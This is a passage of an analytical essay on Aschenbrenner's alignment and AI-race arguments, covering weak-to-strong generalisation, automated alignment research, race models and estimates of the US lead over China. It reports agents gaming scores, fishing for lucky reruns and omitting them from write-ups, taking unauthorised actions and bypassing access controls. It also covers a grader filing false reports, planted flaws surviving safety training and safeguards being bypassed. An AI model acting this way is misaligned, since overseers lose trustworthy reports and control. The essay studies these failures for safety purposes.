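The plan requires people to make a model behave well even when they can't fully check its work. Aschenbrenner's favourite approach is generalisation. If people train a model to be honest on questions they can check, it may also be honest on questions they can't, much as a chatbot that learns from ratings of its English answers tends to behave well in French too. He admits he may be biased, since he helped run the best-known experiment on the idea.

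Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, couldn't study people supervising a superhuman model, because there wasn't one. They had a small language model supervise a large one instead. They trained the small model on correct answers to some task and had it label new questions, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

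share recovered = (score of the strong model trained by the weak one − weak score) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak score)

In a hypothetical example, the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the large model gets 70% after learning from it, and the large model's ceiling is 80%. The share recovered is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or one half. If the large model had copied all the small model's mistakes, the share would be zero.

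In the real experiment, the students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

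The students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task that RLHF requires and the one closest to real alignment work. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also tried a small version of Aschenbrenner's chain of generations, in which the weakest model taught a somewhat larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped a lot on chess puzzles, a little on the language questions, and not at all on predicting preferences. A later mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traced the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also warned that a student trained for too long picks up the teacher's errors.

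The experiment is only loosely comparable to people supervising a superintelligence, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 was trained on human writing that contained good answers before its weak teacher gave it bad ones, but nobody has written down superhuman answers. A superintelligence would also know a great deal about people, so it might give the answers a human rater expects more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's mistakes. And rewarding a student for trusting its own answers works well only if the student knows the right answer and has no reason to hide it. People would most like to know whether both are true of a superintelligence.

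### Checking the work and looking inside

Scalable oversight gives human supervisors AI assistants. A person would struggle to find a bug in a million lines of code but can check a single line that an assistant has flagged. In a version called debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Aschenbrenner expects these methods to help when the work is too long for people to check. He is less hopeful when it is too advanced for them to understand, as it would be if a model invented quantum physics and its supervisors knew only Newtonian physics.

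Interpretability would let researchers look for deception inside the model. Aschenbrenner considers full reverse-engineering a moonshot and has more hope for a lie detector, which would only need to find the internal signals that accompany lying. But a researcher could easily pick the wrong signal, one that tracks what a human rater would believe instead of what the model internally represents as true. The easiest method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works as long as the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing.

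### Handing alignment research to AI

The 2023 scores are now mostly out of date. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small teacher model again had to train a student, this one about eight times larger, to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

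Some of the agents' ideas were simple, such as having the student learn first from the examples its teacher was most confident about, and only then from the rest. The best method also worked on other subjects, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method did well in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they applied the method badly.

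The agents had a large advantage that people aligning a superintelligence would not have. They could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that stored the correct ones and returned a score. Building a server that could reliably score whether a superintelligence was telling the truth would require solving much of the alignment problem first. The agents also tried to get high scores without doing the work. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries.

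Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved on to ten practical problems, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, a team of agents had up to 48 hours to invent training methods that improved a small model's scores on several public tests without making it less capable. The researchers hid one further test from the agents. The best methods improved scores on all ten problems, including on the hidden tests, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

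Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on deception, while human safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a lab could afford many attempts.

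Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version's scores on the ten problems approached those of the version that Anthropic released. This is fairly close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind two years earlier, when he wrote about AI systems helping to align other AI systems.

But people had chosen the ten problems and the tests. Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them, which still seems to require people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how AI agents create new tests for models and found that human researchers were still pivotal, especially in thinking of what to test. It also found that current agents weren't good enough at pinpointing hacks, the tricks that raise a score without solving the problem.

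### Can models invent something new?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which Epoch AI had models invent a training method from scratch. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models tested had seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

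Both write-ups exaggerated. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), while Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Chen and colleagues had also caught some of their alignment agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and they excluded 2.4% of their runs for this and other kinds of cheating. A fake improvement in capabilities research wastes money until somebody tries to use it, but in alignment research it could lead a lab to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

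Newer models did better, partly because their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method without crediting it.

This is mildly good news for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but it may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the evaluation group METR, add that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's research organisation already logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

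Aschenbrenner worried that alignment research would be harder to automate than capabilities research because it has fewer reliable scores. The 2026 experiments suggest that he was right to worry. Agents do very well when they have a reliable score to optimize, and capabilities research has many more of these.

### Agents that misbehave

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. It published four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of these only in August or September.

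A delay of two or three months would be very long in an intelligence explosion. If effective compute grows tenfold every ten weeks, a lab could be training the next generation of models before it finds out what the current one has done.

Some of the agents wrote down doubts about whether they had permission, then carried on. Their readable reasoning revealed what had happened, as Aschenbrenner had hoped it would, but it couldn't prevent anything until somebody read it. Automated graders were also unreliable. One failed to object consistently when an agent bypassed access controls, and another tried to submit false reports about an evaluation. Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders that miss successful cheating reward it, which makes further cheating more likely.

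OpenAI says that since the incidents it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring, and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Blocking internet access is part of what Aschenbrenner had already called the first layer of defence, a data centre without outside connections.

The agents mostly seem to have been pursuing the tasks people gave them, too persistently and with too little regard for limits. This falls far short of a plot against humanity, but it shows that a leading lab can't yet reliably impose the side constraints Aschenbrenner wanted, even on systems much weaker than the ones he was worried about.

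### Ordinary engineering or a single attempt

People who expect ordinary engineering to be enough can find support in the same record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. Engineers made aircraft safer in much the same way, by investigating what went wrong and fixing it.

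In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a further reason for hope. He thinks much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. By the time AI can automate those sciences, companies will have had strong commercial reasons to learn how to check the AI's work. He is less hopeful about the parts of alignment that look more like philosophy or forecasting.

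In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't rely on trial and error to align a superintelligence, because they can practise only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, and if they fail, nobody gets another try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They also don't think AI can solve alignment for us, because a system clever enough to do so would already have to be trustworthy, and people have no good way to tell a correct solution from one that is persuasive but wrong.

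One could reply that a system capable of deceiving everybody would probably have less capable predecessors that tried and got caught. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this, since the agents left plenty of evidence. But researchers know only about the incidents they found. Training that penalises the misbehaviour people catch might eliminate misbehaviour generally, or it might leave the kinds they miss.

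*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI is plotting anything. In the paper's scenario, each generation of agents helps people estimate whether the next one is safe. Some of this work is well defined, like running an experiment, but the rest is fuzzy, like deciding what the results imply about a much more capable model. People make systematic mistakes about fuzzy questions, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become even harder to supervise as agents grow more capable.

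They also worry about how a lab would combine its evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but still one in ten if they all share one blind spot. Agents that are copies of the same model are quite likely to share blind spots, so a lab could commission thousands of studies from them and learn much less than it thought.

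Scientists in other fields also make systematic mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. That mistake was safe, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, but a lab that is wrong about alignment may deploy its system before anyone discovers the error.

The disagreement is partly about speed. Aschenbrenner expects engineering to work "if things continue to progress iteratively", but an intelligence explosion would end that iterative progress. Researchers with a few years between generations could study each failure and check whether the repair held, but with only ten weeks they would have to rely on their AI systems' reports. A race therefore makes the situation more like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Going slower wouldn't satisfy them, because the first truly dangerous system would still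 be a first attempt, but it would give everyone else's methods a better chance of working.

The experiments of 2026 are good evidence that engineering can reduce failures that people know how to measure, perhaps quite quickly, but weak evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet. It would be rash to assume that researchers could solve the second kind within a few years just by working faster.

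### Who decides that it is solved?

No lab can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real chance to seize power, so evidence of its alignment has to be indirect. Some kinds of indirect evidence would be much more convincing than others.

A useful test is for one team to secretly train a bad goal into a model and for another team to try to find it. Aschenbrenner wanted tests like this, and noted early research in which planted flaws survived safety training. A lab could also write down, before training each new model, how it expects the model to misbehave. Correct forecasts for several generations in a row would be a good reason to trust the next one. The field is not close to meeting this standard, since OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't anticipated. Even a lab with a perfect record could be wrong about a model that had learned to behave well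 during tests.

Someone then has to judge the evidence, and at present the labs mostly judge their own. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out what the company will disclose about misbehaving models. This voluntary framework is much better than no disclosure, but a company in a race has obvious reasons to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

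A wartime project would make this harder. Aschenbrenner imagines the endgame in a SCIF, a secure room where officials handle secret intelligence. The people in that room would hear from the project's own scientists, who would rely on the project's own AI systems, and outsiders would have no way to check what the scientists said.

Secret work can still be reviewed independently. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so its weapons scientists have had to judge from indirect evidence whether the bombs still work. Los Alamos and Livermore, longtime rival laboratories, check each other's conclusions in secret, using data from more than a thousand past explosions. Alignment researchers can't match that data, but an AI project could still copy the arrangement by setting up a second team with its own models, its own budget and the authority to refuse approval. Aschenbrenner's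 merger of the AI labs would make such a team harder to find, because the natural reviewers would already work for the project.

He wants leaders to take building each new generation as seriously as launching a military operation. That may be the wrong model, because commanders often attack on ambiguous evidence when waiting seems more dangerous. A commander who insisted on extremely high confidence would rarely attack.

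## Does a larger lead buy more safety?

If alignment takes more time than a close race allows, the obvious remedy is a larger lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave time for safety work and a two-month lead would leave none, but he doesn't estimate how much safety each extra month would add. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had built a simple model of the problem eleven years earlier.

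### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

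A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity measures how much the team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Suppose there are two teams, one is ahead, and both know by how much. The result takes three steps:

1. The leader chooses some level of safety. If the laggard lets it win, the leader's AI works with that probability, and the laggard values this at 1 − enmity. The laggard can therefore expect safety × (1 − enmity).
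2. To overtake, the laggard has to make up for the lead by being less careful. Its own safety has to be slightly below the leader's safety − lead. It values its own success at 1, so it can expect almost exactly that amount.
3. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as safety − lead is no more than safety × (1 − enmity). This simplifies to safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. When the lead is smaller, the leader cuts its precautions so that overtaking isn't worth the risk to the laggard, even though the laggard never builds anything.

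| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead increases safety, at least in this model, but halving enmity has exactly the same effect as doubling the lead. Although Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, their derivation uses only the laggard's. An American leader's safety is therefore limited by how much China would mind an American victory, and American fear of a Chinese victory has no effect. Washington could increase safety by making its own victory less frightening to Beijing. Export controls on chips might lengthen the lead but also increase Chinese enmity, which could leave the risk unchanged.

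The table measures leads in units of capability. Going from no precautions to total safety gives up one unit, so a lead of 0.5 makes up for half of that loss. Nobody can say how long a lead has to be in months or years without knowing how hard alignment is. If total safety takes a delay of six months, which is Aschenbrenner's example, then at an enmity of 1 a two-month lead leaves a 67% chance of disaster and a six-month lead leaves none. If it takes ten years, even a two-year lead leaves an 80% chance at the same enmity.

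### When a gap is worse than a tie

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a more detailed model and got a less reassuring answer. In it, two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can build the technology with what it knows or wait until it knows more. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Before that, it can build either the most powerful version within its reach or a weaker version it understands better.

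A state at the second level can build the weaker version fairly safely. A state at the first level can build something equally powerful, but at higher risk, because it would be working at the limit of its understanding. The laggard would have to be reckless to build anything at all.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its cruder version would work. When this product is high, the laggard gambles, and a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie. When it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous. When it is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. Stafford and colleagues proved this for certain ranges of the model's other parameters, and their calculations showed a similar pattern over many more.

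The two models give different results because they differ in what a trailing team can do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a laggard that can't profitably overtake does nothing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard might win by deploying first, even with a worse system. The second model seems closer to the situation Aschenbrenner describes. If the first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, China could use the six months that America spends on safety to rush out a system it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues found that a leader who expects this may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

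In their model, a lead is safest when it is so long that the laggard has almost no chance and gives up. A medium-sized lead over a capable and hostile rival can be the most dangerous position. A policy that lengthens America's lead from two months to eight could therefore increase the danger, even if a lead of several years would reduce it.

They also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, when each attempt had more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states held back from the most powerful version, at least while one of them led. Below about 17%, both states used it at every stage of the race. Alignment research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would have made each attempt safer but led both states to make dangerous attempts more often. Higher enmity never made their race safer, and reducing it is the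 only advice that follows from both models without conditions.

### What the models leave out

In both models, a team chooses how safe to be and knows how much risk each precaution removes. Alignment researchers can't choose safety this way, so a government could spend six months of its lead on work that had no effect, and it might not be able to tell.

Neither model includes sabotage. In both, a laggard with no chance of winning gives up, but a real government in that position could attack the leader's data centres. The very long lead that looks safest in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives a rival the most reason to attack.

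Both models also leave out the companies inside each country. *Racing to the Precipice* allows for any number of teams, and adding teams raises the chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, each team's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the teams know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But the model assumes that each team minds losing to every other team equally. An American company presumably minds losing to another American company less than the US government minds losing to China.

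The two leading teams in the world are both American. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports a July 2026 ranking of models by how well they write the visible part of websites, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,618. When two companies are that close, neither has much of a lead to use for safety work, however far behind China is. They could still be careful if each were nearly as happy for the other to succeed as to succeed itself. Their investors probably don't feel that way, though their safety researchers may.

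Finally, both models, at least in the versions described here, assume that every team knows every team's position, so they leave out mistakes about who is ahead. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, points out that a team that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. A team that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

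Armstrong and colleagues found that giving teams more information can increase the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 67% when both teams know all the capabilities, but only 50% when neither knows anything, including its own strength. A team that knows its rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing only slightly improves its chance of winning with each corner it cuts. If that is right, publishing accurate estimates of the gap between America and China could be dangerous when the gap is small.

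### How far ahead is America?

Several organisations publish estimates of the American lead anyway. Most take a new Chinese model, find out when an American model first did equally well, and count the months in between.

Epoch AI compares US and Chinese models using an index that combines many benchmarks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company released on 16 June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

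| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking and other cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

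A week after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, another Beijing company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. It took first place in the website ranking with 1,679 points, ahead of every American model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

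Other tests suggest that it hadn't. On the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar difference in hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *On Kimi K3*, an online analysis, adds that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

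Skill at mathematics and hacking is a better guide to who would lead an intelligence explosion than skill at web design, because AI research consists mostly of difficult problems with no familiar solution. A Chinese model can match the best American one in the work that customers see and still be well behind on such problems.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These are differences in test scores, which are a poor measure of the lead in time and tend to shrink when tests become too easy for everyone. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public test of software engineering, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but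 42% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

Months are also an imperfect measure of a lead, because the number depends partly on how recently the leader released something new. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models eight points behind the best closed ones on its index, which it counts as a lag of four months. But Epoch AI also calculated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an eight-point gain would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the closed models had recently improved unusually fast.

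Even so, most of these estimates put the lead at four to eight months, between a sixth and a third of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. America may never have had a two-year lead. A footnote in Situational Awareness cites a Chinese model, Yi-Large, that reached GPT-4's level a little over a year after GPT-4 was released. The longest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

A developer with a seven-month lead could delay for six months and still be one month ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that would be enough, because the leader only has to finish first. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, so he would want much more than one month left after the delay.

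The real lead could be longer than the published figures, which cover only models that outsiders can test, because a company may keep its best system to itself. A lead would also cover more progress during an intelligence explosion. At ten times the normal pace, seven months would contain almost six years of ordinary progress. That would make an American lead more valuable militarily, but it would help alignment only if safety research sped up as much as everything else.

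### How a lead leaks away

If a Chinese spy copied the weights of America's best model, China would immediately have the same model, however long America's lead had been. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no lead takes no safety precautions. The real effect would be less extreme, because America would still have more computing power to run the model and train its successor. But it would lose most of the months it had planned to spend on alignment.

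Stealing research methods does less damage at first than stealing a trained model, because the thief still has to train one. Some people doubt that Chinese labs could use the methods without unwritten practical know-how. Aschenbrenner replies that these labs have shown they can manage large training runs and lack only the methods.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile laggard becomes more careful once it has caught up, but it catches up by learning, which makes it better at controlling the technology as well as more powerful. A laggard that stole the technology would gain the power without the understanding, so the result may not apply to theft. Stafford and colleagues add that if great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other, a leader with only a temporary advantage has a reason to take greater risks to exploit it quickly. Poor security could therefore make America less careful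 even if nothing were stolen.

Chinese developers can also use distillation to catch up without breaking into anything. They train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Distillation isn't illegal, and it saves the follower much of the cost of original research. It works less well for getting ahead, because the answers come from a model that already exists.

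American companies have begun to make distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. An American rule that took effect on 19 November could push the release into 2027, because it restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, but if they are right, the lead may soon start to grow again.

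A company can also give away a lead by publishing its weights. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that one Chinese model had almost the same design as Llama 2, which Meta had released to the public. According to Epoch, anyone with the chips to run the best open-weight model in 2026 was about four months behind the closed models. This applies to Russia and North Korea as well as China, so secrecy at three or four American companies can't produce a long lead over anyone while other companies keep publishing their weights.

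### Would anyone spend it?

A leader that keeps its lead still has to decide to use it for safety. The United States came closest to doing so in the summer of 2026, when its government believed it was ahead and held back its own companies. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the government temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and reached the hacking abilities underneath. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

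These measures delayed the use of finished models but left the companies free to develop better ones. They also addressed misuse by customers rather than alignment. Then Kimi K3 arrived, months before analysts had expected a Chinese model that strong. Fortune suggested that officials might now loosen the controls to keep American companies ahead, though they might also try harder to hold China back. Loosening the controls would fit the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that a smaller lead means fewer precautions.

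Companies have even less reason than governments to wait. A company that paused for six months would be the only one to lose customers, though everyone would benefit from a safer system.

A president could promise now that America will spend the first six months of its lead on alignment, but keeping that promise would be harder than making it. When the time comes, the evidence of danger may be ambiguous, and generals may be asking whether China has made more progress than anyone knows. Each month of delay also shortens the lead, which makes the next month harder to defend. A president who sincerely intended to wait six months might therefore stop after two.

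Governments have dealt with similar temptations by handing the decision to someone else. Many let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians facing an election would like to cut rates whatever they promised earlier. Congress could similarly give an independent body the power to approve each new generation of AI. But a president who thought a war was at stake would look for an emergency exception, and Congress would probably have written one into the law.

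Nuclear history gives little reason to expect the leader in a race to show restraint. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the United States, which had no serious competitor left, tested the first atomic bomb ten weeks later. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the surrender. Fear of a German bomb, which Stafford and colleagues give as part of the reason the United States built its own, can't explain that hurry. The war with Japan can explain some of it, since people were dying every day and the bomb might end the fighting.

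The "missile gap" shows what a leading country may do after discovering that it is ahead. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. The United States was ahead, but the Kennedy administration kept building, and the country ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense at the time, explained in 1967 that Washington had built up its forces as insurance because it couldn't be sure the Soviets wouldn't start a large build-up. An official who learns that China is seven months behind could reason the same way, since the figure doesn't show what China will do next.

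In one counterexample, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The Americans were willing to stop while they thought they were ahead, but they did so together with their main rival. The halt's sudden end is also a good example of the breakout that makes Aschenbrenner distrust treaties.

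A leader can also use its lead to bargain with the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without anyone to enforce it, because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the prize for coming first is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once America is certain to win. If Stafford and Trager are right, that may be too late, because by then America might no longer think China's restraint was worth sharing its discoveries for.

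## Is racing rational if control may fail?

Whether a country should agree to hold back depends on what it expects to gain by winning, and a country that might lose control of its own superintelligence should expect to gain less. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford make the stronger claim that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They accept the racers' premises for the sake of argument and work out what else follows.

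### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. The advantage has to arrive suddenly, because a rival could match gradual progress or interfere with it. It also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, because China could resist American coercion if it could still destroy American cities.

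If all of that is true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has a strong reason to stop it. It might hack data centres and chip factories or strike them with conventional missiles, hoping that a limited attack wouldn't start a nuclear war. It would have to act before America finished the system. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

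They consider three ways America might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then America has no rival to race. America might hide the project, but it would use too much electricity, hardware and staff to stay hidden. Or China might not attack because it thinks it can win the race, but then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

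This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, since the long lead he wants is also the most likely to provoke an attack. Good security makes this worse, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing America's work.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely America is to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that losing control would be both more harmful and more likely if superintelligence can give one country a decisive advantage. It would be more harmful because a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because one country's system could get that far ahead only if progress were extremely fast, which is when existing methods of control are most likely to fail and researchers have the least time to invent new ones. Someone who expects slower progress has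 less reason to worry about control, but also less reason to race.

The last danger is a coup, which would become much easier even if the system worked perfectly. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. Katzke and Futerman think the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. The public should choose those principles, but a fast, secret project leaves the public out.

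The weakest step is the claim that America has no reason to race if China hasn't recognised the importance of AGI. Aschenbrenner thought China probably hadn't yet, and he wanted America to start early because it might do so later. A government could reasonably hope to finish before its rival noticed, although announcing a Manhattan Project would make the rival more likely to notice.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that governments would behave so logically. They also fear war and loss of control, and add that America could lose a race it had started. But they think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless data centre. That might change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

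They are more worried about a war that starts by mistake. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might believe they were ahead. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A country falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. The rational attack that Katzke and Futerman describe may be less likely than a war by mistake, but a race would make both more dangerous.

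### The payoff that matters

Someone could accept all of this and still think that America has to race because China will. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this makes sense. American officials believe that if they build a superintelligence, they have a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they race, even though losing control would be a disaster for everyone on Earth. But an agreement with China could lower the 20%, and if it fell to 5%, the same officials would hold back.

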